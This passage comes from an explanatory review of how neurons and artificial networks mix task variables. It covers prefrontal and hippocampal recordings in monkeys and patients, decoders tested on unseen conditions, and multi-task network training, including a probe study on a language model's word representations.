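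This suggests that the monkeys needed the nonlinear mixing to respond correctly, but the evidence is correlational. The team argues that nonlinear mixing is more sensitive to influences from outside the task. In a network model in *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, adding noise to the input made units with more complex selectivity lose it first, and the model's performance fell along with the mixing. A distracted monkey could lose its nonlinear mixing and also lose track of the task, without the first causing the second.

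### What mixing costs

With 24 dimensions for 24 conditions, a readout can learn any grouping of those conditions, but training on them may teach it nothing about a twenty-fifth. Wójcik and colleagues showed this in a simulated population whose neurons had random sensitivities to colour, to shape and to the exclusive or of the two. A linear decoder could read all three variables, but when it was trained on some conditions and tested on others, it performed at chance for all three. The cosine formula of Yang and colleagues predicts this result for colour and shape. The simulation draws all the sensitivities from the same distribution, so the plain response and the interaction are about equally strong and the cosine is close to zero.

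Kaufman and colleagues also consider this loss of generalization a drawback of nonlinear mixing. They say that mixing may make a code sensitive to noise, since a modest change in firing rates can correspond to a very different condition, but that the extra space between conditions sometimes makes the code more robust.

Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, work out this benefit. They consider stimuli with K features and codes in which each neuron responds to one combination of O feature values. With shape and colour, an order-1 code has neurons for "square" and "red", and an order-2 code has a neuron for "red square". Most decoding errors confuse the stimuli whose activity patterns are closest together, so they compare the squared distance between the closest patterns with the energy spent on spikes. Their expressions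 for the two quantities give

squared distance / energy = 2·C(K−1, O−1) / C(K, O) = 2O/K

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The ratio rises with the order of the code. For shape and colour it is 1 without mixing and 2 with it, so for the same energy the mixed code puts the closest patterns farther apart. In many cases Johnston and colleagues found that mixing reduced decoding errors by orders of magnitude.

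For two features, the order-2 code best protects familiar stimuli from confusion, but it does not let a decoder generalize to new ones. Each stimulus has its own neuron, so the direction from triangle to square among red stimuli is at right angles to the direction among blue ones. A shape decoder trained on red stimuli would therefore perform at chance on blue ones.

Fusi and colleagues describe a case where fewer dimensions help a readout even when it isn't tested on new conditions. Two neurons respond to sound, one for each ear, and the readout must judge which ear receives the louder sound. Trained on only six noisy examples, it may learn a badly tilted boundary. Keeping only the difference between the two neurons' responses removes the misleading direction, and six examples are then enough. They conclude that the brain has to discard irrelevant variables and mix the rest.

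The brain also can't mix every variable, because the number of conditions doubles with each yes-or-no variable added. Tye and colleagues calculate that representing V such variables at full dimensionality takes on the order of 2ⱽ neurons, or about a million for 20 variables. If the 20 variables are split evenly between two separate tasks, about 2,000 neurons are enough. They propose that brain rhythms and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how neurons respond) determine which variables are mixed at a given moment.

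Some cases fall between full mixing and none. In the distorted square, for example, a weak interaction let a decoder read out the exclusive or while reducing transfer only slightly. The strength of the nonlinear part therefore matters more than whether a statistical test can detect it.

### How much of the mixing is nonlinear

Researchers disagree about how neurons mix variables. Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, recorded 694 neurons in four prefrontal regions of two monkeys. The monkeys had to remember a location on a screen, and a separate cue, shown before or after the location, told them how large the reward would be. Many of the 139 neurons in the ventrolateral region coded both location and reward. But the interaction between the two was no stronger than during the fixation period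 before the trial, when the monkeys had seen neither cue. Cavanagh and colleagues concluded that most neurons with mixed selectivity combined the variables linearly.

Even so, the code for location transferred poorly between cue orders. By the second delay the monkeys had the same information whichever cue had come first, but a classifier trained on trials with one order could barely decode the location from trials with the other. Linear mixing of location and reward keeps the coding direction for location constant across rewards, but that direction can still change with a third variable, such as cue order. Researchers who find that two variables mix linearly therefore still need to test transfer across all the others that might change.

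*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports the opposite: linear mixing appears "only marginally" in recordings. It cites *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which reports that the balance between linear and nonlinear mixing also differs between brain areas. Kaufman and colleagues treat the prevalence of nonlinear mixing as an open question.

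Differences between tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Cavanagh and colleagues' monkeys could respond correctly from the location alone, without combining it with the reward, while the monkeys in the 2013 study had to combine the objects with their order. A mouse experiment in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* fits this explanation. Trained mice ran through a maze and compared a cue with one they remembered. Four untrained mice ran through the same maze and saw the same cues but didn't have to choose, so the researchers could check whether the mixing was just a by-product of vision. They report that mixed selectivity emerged through learning. But mixing declined with training in Wójcik and colleagues' monkeys.

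The mixing is also not completely random. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity seen in PFC* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) found that models with fixed random connections only partly explained the selectivity of neurons recorded during a two-object memory task. A simulation of purely random mixing may therefore overstate how badly a decoder would transfer in a real brain.

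High SD does not show how strong the nonlinear part is. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* reports that SD stayed near its maximum in every cortical region it covers. This could still be compatible with mostly linear mixing, because the distorted square also had a high SD, and a test on single neurons could easily miss an interaction as weak as the one that distorted the square.

### From a possible readout to an actual one

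The linear readout in these studies is analysis software. Fusi and colleagues chose it as a yardstick because the mere presence of information means little. The retina already contains all the information needed for sight, but the brain needs the whole visual system to use it. The readout is a weighted sum with a threshold, which is simple enough for one unit of an artificial network to compute. If such a unit can read a variable, they assume that the brain can too.

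The 2013 study gives this assumption some support by training a simulated neuron to perform a new task on the recorded activity. The simulation shows that a real neuron with the right inputs and connection strengths could do the same. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex alone can't show whether any neuron has those connections. The monkeys' behaviour required very few of the 16.8 million classifications, but the team argues that neurons inside a circuit may need many more, because each has to produce the right output at every moment of the trial.

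A linear decoder may also miss variables that are available to a neuron, because single neurons may perform nonlinear operations in their dendrites, the branches that receive their inputs. The 2013 team does not rule out that these operations matter.

High dimensionality also does not show what the mixing is for. Johnston and colleagues found nonlinear mixing in recordings where it gave no behaviourally useful linear readout, so its purpose there could be to protect against noise. Kaufman and colleagues call for experiments that intervene on nonlinear mixing. To test the readout argument, an experiment would have to weaken the interactions between variables while leaving the responses to single variables intact, and then check whether the animal fails specifically on decisions that depend on combinations of variables.

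## Recordings that tested decoders on unseen conditions

Studies of single neurons don't show how well a decoder would transfer in a real brain. Researchers have measured this more directly in monkeys and people by training a decoder on recordings from some conditions and testing it on the rest. They found that transfer depends on the brain area, the moment in a trial and the stage of learning. Transfer can also change while ordinary decoding accuracy stays the same.

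### A hidden rule in three brain areas

The monkeys in the study by Bernardi and colleagues had to keep track of a context that was rarely shown. A coloured frame marked the context on about a tenth of the trials, and the analysis left those trials out. On the rest, the monkeys had to work out the context from the results of their own responses. The context switched every 50 to 70 trials, which reversed the correct action for all four images. On the first image after a switch, the monkeys scored below chance, as expected if they were still following the old rule. They scored above chance on the other three images the first time each one appeared in the new context, so they were not relearning the images one at a time.

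The recordings covered 629 neurons in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex, both parts of the frontal lobe. Bernardi and colleagues analysed activity in two consecutive windows of 900 milliseconds. The first ended 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, too early for the image to affect these areas, so the activity could reflect only the context and the events of the previous trial. The second covered the period when the monkey was choosing its action.

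In the first window, decoders could read most of the 35 dichotomies in every area, but very few variables transferred to held-out conditions. Context and the previous trial's reward transferred in all three areas. The previous action transferred in the two frontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although an ordinary decoder could read it there. Bernardi and colleagues found that the conditions of each context clustered only in the hippocampus, so an analysis that looked for clusters would have missed the abstract code for context in the frontal areas.

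Before the image appeared, ordinary decoding accuracy for context in the anterior cingulate cortex was about 0.9, and cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) was about 0.8. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also held context in an abstract format just before the image appeared. After the image appeared, CCGP in the dorsolateral area fell to chance within about a second, although ordinary decoding accuracy was about 0.9.

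After the image, context was only weakly abstract in the anterior cingulate cortex but remained more abstract in the hippocampus. Decoders for the planned action and the expected reward transferred to unseen conditions in all three areas.

The decision may explain the change. The correct action depends on the combination of image and context, so the monkey has to mix the two nonlinearly. Shattering dimensionality (SD) rose from 0.70–0.75 in the first window to 0.88–0.89 in the second. In the worked example, a stronger interaction likewise raised SD and lowered transfer. But the decision takes very little time, and Bernardi and colleagues did not have enough data to measure the geometry during it. They say confirming the explanation will require recordings from more neurons.

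### What changed when the monkeys made mistakes

The monkeys responded correctly about 90 percent of the time, which left few errors to study. To make the most of them, Bernardi and colleagues trained context decoders on correct trials only and then tested them on other correct trials and on error trials. They used the window before the image and 180 neurons per area. They also left out the first five trials after each switch, when a monkey might not yet have noticed the change. The drops in accuracy on error trials, with one standard deviation, were:

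| Area | Drop in CCGP | Drop in ordinary decoding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

All three drops in CCGP are statistically significant, and none of the drops in ordinary accuracy are. But in the two frontal areas, ordinary accuracy fell by nearly as much as CCGP, and its drop missed significance because its standard deviation was about three times as large. The data are compatible with no loss of ordinary accuracy, but also with a larger loss than that of CCGP. They therefore don't show that the monkeys still represented the context on error trials but in a less general format. A better test would compare the two drops directly.

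The safer conclusion is that the code for context transfers less well just before a mistake. The monkeys may not have needed an abstract code to do the task. Bernardi and colleagues point out that an animal could adjust to a switch by memorising a large table of possible trial sequences, without representing context as a separate variable.

### People who did and did not infer the rule

In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) used a similar task with neurosurgical patients. They found that only the hippocampus held several task variables in an abstract format at once, and only after patients had learned to infer the hidden context. Courellis's thesis, *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (2025), describes the experiment in detail.

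Seventeen patients with epilepsy saw one of four images at a time and pressed a left or right button. Every 15 to 32 trials the context changed without warning, which reversed the correct button for all four images. A correct answer earned 25 or 5 cents, depending on the image and the context. The patients completed 42 sessions, each with new images. The analysis covers the 36 sessions in which they performed above chance on trials that required no inference. The recordings from these sessions include 2,694 neurons from six brain areas, 494 of them from the hippocampus.

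In some sessions the patients adjusted to a switch after a single error, as the monkeys did. In others they did poorly on each image until they had seen it again in the new context, but did well by the end of a block. Courellis sorted the sessions by accuracy on the first new image after the initial error. The patients had learned the individual answers in both groups of sessions, so the groups differ mainly in inference. The main results also held when Courellis compared only sessions with similar accuracy on the other trials.

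In the sessions with inference, decoders could read context from hippocampal activity, and CCGP for context was above chance. In the sessions without inference, neither was true. This comparison can't distinguish a difference in the code's format from a difference in whether the code is present, because a decoder that can't read a variable at all can't transfer either. A second analysis distinguishes these better. It uses only two of the images at a time, which gives four conditions (two images in two contexts), as in the worked example. An ordinary decoder for context had an accuracy of 0.63 without inference and 0.67 with it, which is not a significant difference. But when the decoder was trained on one image and tested on the other, it performed at chance in the sessions without inference and significantly better in the sessions with it.

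The dissociation in the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex therefore also appears in the human hippocampus, between sessions in which patients made inferences and sessions in which they did not. Decoders for the images changed in the same way. They distinguished two images about equally well in both groups of sessions (0.73 and 0.76), but they transferred better between contexts in the sessions with inference. The ventral temporal cortex, a visual area, showed no such change. Almost three quarters of its recorded neurons responded differently to different images, and its code for the images already transferred well between contexts in the sessions without inference.

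In the sessions with inference, all three quantities in the transfer formula of Yang and colleagues (distance, noise and cosine) had changed in the helpful direction for context:

- The distance between the two contexts was 5.0 spikes per second instead of 4.3, although the average distance across all 35 dichotomies was smaller (4.2 instead of 5.8).
- The variance along the coding directions was lower, by about as much as one would expect from the lower firing rates.
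- Context changed the firing of image-selective neurons more consistently. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means that a neuron's firing changes in the same direction for all four images, the average score was 2.9 instead of 1.8.

On average, hippocampal neurons fired 60 percent less in the sessions with inference than in those without, but a few unusually active sessions without inference exaggerated the difference. Without those sessions, the difference was 32 percent, and the geometric results stayed the same.

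The patients' results on error trials were clearer than the monkeys'. Just before a mistake, decoders could not read context from the hippocampus, and the parallelism score (PS) for context was at chance. The patients' errors therefore coincided with a loss of both ordinary decodability and the abstract format.

Other areas also had abstract codes, but for fewer variables. In the presupplementary motor area, for example, the code for the button press was abstract in the sessions with inference. The anterior cingulate cortex encoded context only before the image appeared. Courellis suggests that context might first emerge in the hippocampus and spread to the cortex with long training. This would explain why Bernardi and colleagues found it in all three areas of their highly trained monkeys. Neither study followed the same subjects long enough to test this.

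### The effect of explaining the rule

After the first session, the experimenters explained the task's hidden structure to every patient. A second session with new images followed a break of about four minutes. Courellis compared three groups of patients who had learned the individual answers in both sessions.

Five patients made inferences only after the explanation. In their second session, context became decodable in the hippocampus and CCGP for context rose above chance. The share of hippocampal neurons tuned to context increased from 6 of 75 to 17 of 93. Four patients heard the same explanation but still made no inferences, and their hippocampal neurons carried no detectable code for context in either session. The remaining three had already worked out the structure during the first session. Their PS for context was high in both sessions, but CCGP was not significant in either, possibly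 because few neurons were recorded in this group.

The code appeared only in patients who used the explanation, so hearing the rule was not enough. The five who changed are especially informative because Courellis could compare each of them before and after, whereas the main comparison partly involves different people. The evidence is still limited, because CCGP in these five patients only just reached significance (p = 0.047) and Courellis grouped patients by their behaviour. Everyone received the explanation, so the study also can't separate its effect from that of another session's practice.

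The populations in this study were also artificial. The 494 hippocampal neurons amount to about 14 per session, too few for this kind of analysis, so Courellis pooled neurons across patients and sessions. The resulting geometry describes a composite of many brains. A partial check supports the pooling. Courellis split the sessions with inference into two random groups and used some of the conditions to align them. The code for context then carried over from one group to the other on the remaining conditions. The same procedure failed for sessions without inference.

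### Recording from the first day of learning

Bernardi and colleagues began recording only after their monkeys had mastered the task, whereas Wójcik and colleagues began on the first day. Their two monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and the exclusive or of the two determined whether a reward followed. For example, a blue circle followed by a square led to a reward, as did a green circle followed by a diamond, but the other two combinations did not. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze fixed. As they learned the rule, they increasingly looked away early on trials that would bring no reward, and Wójcik and colleagues used this to measure learning.

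In the first experiment, the researchers recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex and divided the sessions into four stages of learning. In the first stage, decoders could read the colour, the shape, their exclusive or, and the width of the shape, which never affected the reward. By the fourth stage, SD had fallen, as had accuracy for colour, shape and width, but accuracy for the exclusive or had not. The sensitivities of single neurons to colour, shape and their interaction were at first indistinguishable from random mixing, but later moved towards a pattern in which neurons respond only to the interaction.

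Transfer for the exclusive or also improved, but this result is hard to interpret because the exclusive or in this task is identical to whether a reward is coming. A monkey that has learned the rule expects a drink after both rewarded combinations, so a decoder could transfer using only a general signal of that expectation.

The second experiment avoids this problem. Wójcik and colleagues added two new colours, pink and khaki, which had the same meanings as blue and green. They tested decoders for context, meaning which shape the colour makes rewarding, on activity from before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming. They recorded 356 neurons in this experiment, again from the first session with the new colours onwards.

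Ordinary decoding accuracy for context did not change significantly between the first and last stages. Transfer between the old and new colours increased, and by the end it matched ordinary accuracy. Single neurons changed in a similar way. In the first stage, a neuron's response to context with the old colours was not significantly correlated with its response with the new ones (the correlation was −0.15). In the last stage, the correlation was 0.37. But transfer at the population level was already above chance in the first stage, so learning strengthened a code that was partly shared from the start.

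SD fell with learning in these monkeys, but in the patients' hippocampus it was higher in the sessions with inference (0.62, compared with 0.57). Transfer improved in both cases, so an analyst can't judge from a change in SD alone whether a code is becoming more general. Wójcik and colleagues suspect that the design of the task matters. Their monkeys saw the complete task from the first session, and one feature was always irrelevant. In other studies, including those with a hidden context, animals learn a task in parts or switch between rules, so information that is useless now may be needed again soon.

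Wójcik and colleagues moved the electrodes before every session to pick up new cells, so they recorded a different sample of neurons at each stage of learning. The recordings show that the population as a whole changed, but they can't show how any particular neuron changed.

### New to the decoder, familiar to the animal

The monkeys were familiar with the conditions that Bernardi and colleagues held out, and the patients also went through all eight conditions repeatedly within a session. A code might transfer between these conditions only because experience with each one aligned their representations. If so, it might still fail to transfer to a new situation.

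Transfer for context was weaker in the first stage, when the colours pink and khaki were new, than after weeks of training with them. In this case, much of the general format came after experience with the conditions treated as unseen. But prior learning did help in other ways. In their first three sessions with the new colours, the monkeys distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials better than they had in their first three sessions with the old ones. The code for the exclusive or also transferred strongly from the first stage onward. Wójcik and colleagues attribute this to the shapes, which were the same for both sets of colours.

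Bernardi and colleagues propose testing monkeys in situations they have never seen. Experimenters could introduce a new cue for each of the two contexts to monkeys that already know both, showing the cue with only three of that context's four conditions. If context has an abstract format, the monkeys should respond correctly the first time the cue appears with the fourth condition. CCGP for all the other possible groupings would similarly predict which new cues should generalize. Bernardi and colleagues expect such experiments to be very difficult, because each session would need many situations that are new to the monkey.

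### Codes that transfer upside down

A decoder can also fail to transfer even though the variable can still be decoded. Chericoni and colleagues recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 patients who played a chasing game. Each patient used a joystick to move a circle around the screen and catch one of up to two fleeing squares, the prey. The hippocampal activity simultaneously carried information about the positions of the patient's circle, the prey the patient went on to catch and the other prey. An eye tracker also recorded where some of the patients were looking.

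Chericoni and colleagues trained a linear decoder to tell whether one of these positions was on the left or the right of the screen and then tested it on another:

| Trained on the position of | Tested on the position of | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Chosen prey | 0.73 |
| Player | Unchosen prey | 0.32 |
| Chosen prey | Unchosen prey | 0.26 |
| Gaze | Player | 0.79 |
| Gaze | Chosen prey | 0.62 |
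| Gaze | Unchosen prey | 0.44 (not significant) |

For the unchosen prey, the decoders trained on the player and on the chosen prey are both inverted decoders.

Another analysis from the same study shows that a measure of similarity between codes can miss an inversion. Chericoni and colleagues reduced the code for each position to four dimensions and predicted one code from another with a linear transformation. Of the pairs they report, the codes for the two prey were the most closely related, and the prediction accounted for 92 percent of the variance. Yet this pair had the lowest transfer accuracy in the table. Both results can hold because swapping left and right is a linear transformation.

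The inversion needs more support before anyone bases a theory on it. The significance tests compare the scores with those from shuffled labels, a baseline that CCGP exceeds too easily. The positions in a chase are also correlated. A player closing in on one prey is often on the same side of the screen as that prey, and the other prey may tend to be on the opposite side. Chericoni and colleagues estimated the neurons' spatial responses with a regression that includes the different positions together, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

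A decoder can also score below chance when the code is stable and the labels reverse. Suppose an analyst trains a decoder for the button press on the patients' data from context 1, where two of the images require the left button and the other two the right. The decoder can succeed by distinguishing the two pairs of images. Context 2 swaps the buttons, so if the code for the image pairs stays the same, the decoder will give the wrong answer. Courellis notes that a high CCGP for the image pairs therefore forces CCGP for the button press below chance, and that a high CCGP for the button press does the same to CCGP for the image pairs. The patients' hippocampus had the first pattern and the monkeys' hippocampus the second. Before concluding that a code has flipped, an analyst should check whether another variable predicted the labels during training and the opposite labels during the test.

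### Why an animal might give up some transfer

Neural activity that makes a decoder transfer poorly may be useful to the animal. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, recorded 929 neurons in five reward-related brain areas of six monkeys. The monkeys chose between two gambles that appeared one after the other, one on each side of the screen. To choose well, a monkey had to know which value belonged to which side.

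The three neurons from the worked example can illustrate the difficulty. Let p be the side of an offer (−1 for left, +1 for right) and v its value (−1 for low, +1 for high), so that an offer produces the activity (p, v, d·p·v). Assume that two offers together produce the sum of their separate activities. A high offer on the left with a low one on the right gives (0, 0, −2d). The opposite arrangement gives (0, 0, 2d). If d is 0, the two arrangements look identical, and a downstream neuron can tell that there is one high and one low offer but not which is where. Only the interaction neuron distinguishes them, and interactions are what reduces transfer. With the same noise as before, the accuracies are:

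| | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which side has the high offer | 0.50 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| Value on the right, decoder trained on the left | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The theory of Johnston and colleagues has the same structure but covers more features and more values per feature. For a given level of noise, the rate of mix-ups between offers depends only on the size of the interaction. The error rate on the untrained side increases with the size of the interaction and decreases with the strength of the plain response to value. An intermediate code can keep both error rates low, as in the middle column, but the range of such codes shrinks as the number of features or values grows.

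In the recordings, most areas had intermediate codes. The directions for left and right values were correlated in four of the five areas, but less than they would be if the two sides shared one code. A classifier trained to tell high from low values on left offers did better than chance on right offers in all five areas, with about the accuracy the theory predicted. The ventral striatum was nearer the shared extreme, with no significant interaction, which favours transfer, and the posterior cingulate cortex was nearer the other, with the most separate codes for the two sides. A low CCGP may therefore reflect something useful, such as keeping two similar items apart.

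Johnston and colleagues also looked for signs of mix-ups in the monkeys' choices. They trained decoders to tell which side had the better offer, using only trials on which the monkey chose the better offer. When the monkey chose the worse offer, the decoder's output pointed less strongly to the correct side in the orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, but not in the pregenual cingulate cortex. Decoders for whether the first or second offer was better showed no such drop in any of the three areas. Each decoder used neurons from a single session, which avoids pooling across days. However, only 12 sessions had enough neurons, and just two of them were from the posterior cingulate cortex.

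Distraction could account for this link, as it could for the errors in the memory task with 24 conditions, but it less easily explains a further result. The recorded activity distinguished the two arrangements of a high and a low offer better than arrangements in which both offers were high or both were low. The monkeys should therefore have made more bad choices when both offers were high or both were low, and they did, even when the difference in expected value was the same. This is still only a correlation between geometry and behaviour, as are the links to behaviour in the other recordings, because none of these experiments altered the geometry of a code to see whether the animal's or patient's choices would change.

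## Training experiments: when networks form general codes

Recordings can show that a variable is in an abstract format, but not what produced that format. With an artificial network, an experimenter can choose the task, repeat the training from scratch and read every unit. The experimenter can therefore test whether the task determines which variables transfer to unseen conditions.

Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether the handwritten digit in an image, from 1 to 8, was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. The network had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 100 units each. The eight digits correspond to the eight conditions of the monkeys' task, so they also have 35 balanced dichotomies. A digit's parity and numerical size have little to do with its appearance. A handwritten 1 can look like a 7 but not much like a 3, even though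 the correct answers for 1 and 3 are the same.

After training, a linear decoder could read all 35 dichotomies from the second hidden layer with accuracy close to 1, and shattering dimensionality (SD) was 0.96. Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) was above chance for only two dichotomies, parity and size. One of the other 33 separates the primes (2, 3, 5 and 7) from the rest. A probe for primality would therefore have been almost perfectly accurate on new images of the same digits, even though the training task never required the network to separate primes from other digits and the code did not transfer to held-out digits.

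A network can also form an abstract representation of a variable that is not one of its outputs. Bernardi and colleagues trained another network on a simulated version of the monkeys' task, with rewards instead of correct answers as the training signal. In a considerable fraction of runs, the last layer represented context in an abstract format, even though context was neither an input nor an output. The network had to infer the context because the correct action depended on it. The geometry varied from run to run, so the task alone did not determine it.

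### Learning many tasks at once

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) asked how many tasks a network must learn before it recovers all the variables behind its inputs. A first network mixed the five continuous variables of each stimulus into a code with about 190 dimensions, in which only about 4 percent of the units responded to any one stimulus. A decoder trained on this code for half of the stimulus space did much worse on the other half.

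A second network received this scrambled code and learned several yes-or-no tasks. Each task divided the five-dimensional space with a flat boundary at a random angle, so its answer depended on a weighted sum of all five variables. Johnston and Fusi then trained a decoder for a new task of this kind on half of the space and tested it on the other half. They also ran a stricter test, using linear regression to predict a variable's exact value in the unseen half.

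With only one task, the activity of the last hidden layer collapsed onto a line, and with two tasks it lay mostly in a plane. With eight tasks, the decoder's accuracy in the unseen half exceeded 90 percent, and with nine, the regression explained more than 80 percent of the variance there. When each task applied to only part of the space, like a rule for judging one kind of fruit, the network needed 14 tasks to reach both levels.

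The explanation is that the tasks' answers overlap. In a simplified version of the network, the error for a stimulus x is

error = ½ Σᵢ (sign(aᵢ·x) − wᵢ·r(x))²

where aᵢ contains the weights that define task i, sign(aᵢ·x) is the correct answer (+1 or −1), r(x) is the activity of the last hidden layer and wᵢ contains the output weights for that task. The error is smallest when r(x) is a linear transformation of the correct answers. Training therefore strengthens a part of the activity that has as many dimensions as the answers do. Ten unrelated answers would need ten dimensions, but these ten all depend on the same five variables, so they vary mainly in about five. The tasks end up sharing directions, and the shared directions follow the variables.

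A linear readout of the scrambled input could already perform the tasks well, so the network did not have to change the code to do them. The abstract format came from the way training adjusts weights, so a network can do its tasks well without it.

This sharing fails when the tasks' answers are unrelated. To create such tasks, Johnston and Fusi divided the stimulus space into a grid and labelled each cell "yes" or "no" at random. The answers to different grid tasks are nearly uncorrelated, so 15 tasks need about 15 dimensions. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not form a strongly abstract code for the five variables. But networks trained on 15 of the original tasks and more than 45 grid tasks still formed a strongly abstract code. They kept the shared directions and added a smaller nonlinear part for the grid tasks, so their code resembled the distorted square.

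Transfer was also limited when the inputs were so tangled that a linear decoder did poorly on them even after training on the whole space. The network still formed a code that let yes-or-no decoders transfer, but the regression could fall to chance in the unseen half.

In most of these tests, the network had already been trained on the stimuli held out from the decoder, just as the monkeys were already familiar with theirs. In a test without this weakness, Johnston and Fusi trained networks on tasks about the position and rotation of pictured chairs, leaving some chairs out of the training altogether. Decoders trained on the familiar chairs worked on the new ones for yes-or-no questions, but less well for exact values. With simple flat shapes in place of chairs, decoders worked for both. The images first passed through a network already trained to recognise objects, so chairs in general were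 probably not new to the system.

### Why accurate answers reveal the variables

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, prove a related result for any system that performs such tasks optimally, however it learned them. The system receives a series of noisy observations of a point and has to judge on which side of several boundaries the point lies. An optimal answer is a probability. If μ is the best estimate of the point after t observations with noise of standard deviation σ, the probability for task i is

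pᵢ = Φ( √t · (cᵢ·μ − bᵢ) / σ )

When cᵢ has length 1, cᵢ·μ − bᵢ is the distance from the estimate to boundary i. If σ is 0.2 and the system has made four observations, an answer of 0.84 means that the estimate lies 0.1 beyond the boundary, and an answer of 0.98 means that it lies about 0.2 beyond. If there are at least as many tasks as variables and the boundaries face in enough different directions, these distances determine μ, just as distances from two walls determine a position in a room.

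The argument depends on noise, because without it every answer would be exactly 0 or 1 and would show only which side of the boundary the input was on. In simulations, Vafidis and colleagues found that networks trained with more noise transferred better, even though they made more mistakes on the training tasks.

A network usually produces a probability by passing a weighted sum of its hidden activity through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that closely resembles Φ. The weighted sum is therefore roughly proportional to the distance, which makes μ a linear function of the hidden activity. Vafidis and colleagues conclude that the code is abstract, but this linearity is a weaker property than transfer. In the three-neuron example at d = 1, neuron 1 was enough to read context, yet a decoder trained at one value did no better than chance at the other. The theorem guarantees that some decoder works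 in every condition, but not that training on only some of the conditions will find it.

The simulations support the stronger claim. With two variables, Vafidis and colleagues trained a linear decoder on three quadrants of the space and tested it on the fourth. For recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time, the decoder explained 96 percent of the variance in the unseen quadrant, versus 97 percent for a decoder trained on all four. Small transformers did almost perfectly when trained on at least as many tasks as there were variables, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks.

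### How the format changes during training

Yang and colleagues derive the whole course of learning for a linear network with one hidden layer, assuming that its output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer. Each input combines two binary concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Their abstraction score for shape is the cosine of the angle between the direction that codes shape among red stimuli and the direction that codes it among blue stimuli.

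Let ν be the squared length of the interaction between shape and colour, divided by the squared length of the contribution of shape alone. The earlier formula for the cosine then becomes (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). The inputs and the targets (the outputs the network has to learn) each have their own value of ν.

During training, the strength s of each contribution in the hidden layer (proportional to its squared length) changes at the rate

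ds/dt = 2γ·s·x·y / (1 + γs)²

Here x is the strength of the same contribution in the inputs, y is its strength in the targets and γ is a constant. While s is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to x·y. Once s is large, the growth slows down, and s becomes proportional to √(x·y). The hidden layer's ν therefore ends up as the geometric mean of the other two:

final cosine = (1 − √(ν_inputs · ν_targets)) / (1 + √(ν_inputs · ν_targets))

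The table gives the result for several cases. The last column applies their transfer formula to test means four standard deviations of noise apart.

| ν of inputs | ν of targets | Final cosine | Accuracy on the unseen colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.33 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the inputs have no consistent direction for shape (their cosine is 0), but the targets specify shape and colour separately, and training produces a perfectly shared direction. The digit network had targets of this kind. In the other rows, the targets also depend on the combination of shape and colour, which reduces transfer. In the last row, the combination matters more than shape itself, which inverts the decoder.

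The cosine can be higher during training than at the end. Growth is exponential at first, so a contribution with a somewhat larger x·y soon becomes much larger than the other. If the network starts with very small weights and the product of the two ν values is below 1, the cosine rises close to 1 and stays there for a long time before the interaction catches up. A probe that transfers at one stage of training may therefore not transfer at a later stage.

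Extra layers bring the final cosine closer to that of the targets. If the cosine is 0.2 in the inputs and 0.8 in the targets, a network with one hidden layer ends at 0.57 and a network with nine ends at 0.77. Yang and colleagues also trained small image networks that break most of their assumptions, and found the same trends. In recordings from macaque visual cortex, they compared V4 with the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of processing. A decoder for whether an object has limbs (tables are counted as having them) had a transfer accuracy of 0.60 in the inferotemporal cortex and 0.37 in V4.

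Practical networks also apply a nonlinear function to the input of each unit. With ReLU, a common choice that sets negative values to zero, the targets have less influence and the inputs have more. Even if the targets contain no interaction and shape and colour are equally strong, the cosine reaches 1 only when the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the contribution of shape. As the interaction gets stronger, the cosine falls towards −1, so training on targets without an interaction does not guarantee a general code.

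Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide layers, ReLU-like functions and one S-shaped function never increase the magnitude of the cosine and usually reduce it. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, using 18 language pairs. For each language pair, they took 80 word pairs, such as "water" and "agua", and used the difference between the two words' activations as a concept vector. The abstraction score was the mean cosine over all 3,160 combinations of two concept vectors. In the final layer, the score averaged 0.207. Making the nonlinear function in the last block linear raised the average to 0.242, and the score increased for all 18 language pairs.

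They also trained probes to distinguish the two languages on 40 of the word pairs and tested them on the other 40. The change to the last block raised average accuracy from 94.4 to 95.3 percent, and only the French–Spanish probe got worse.

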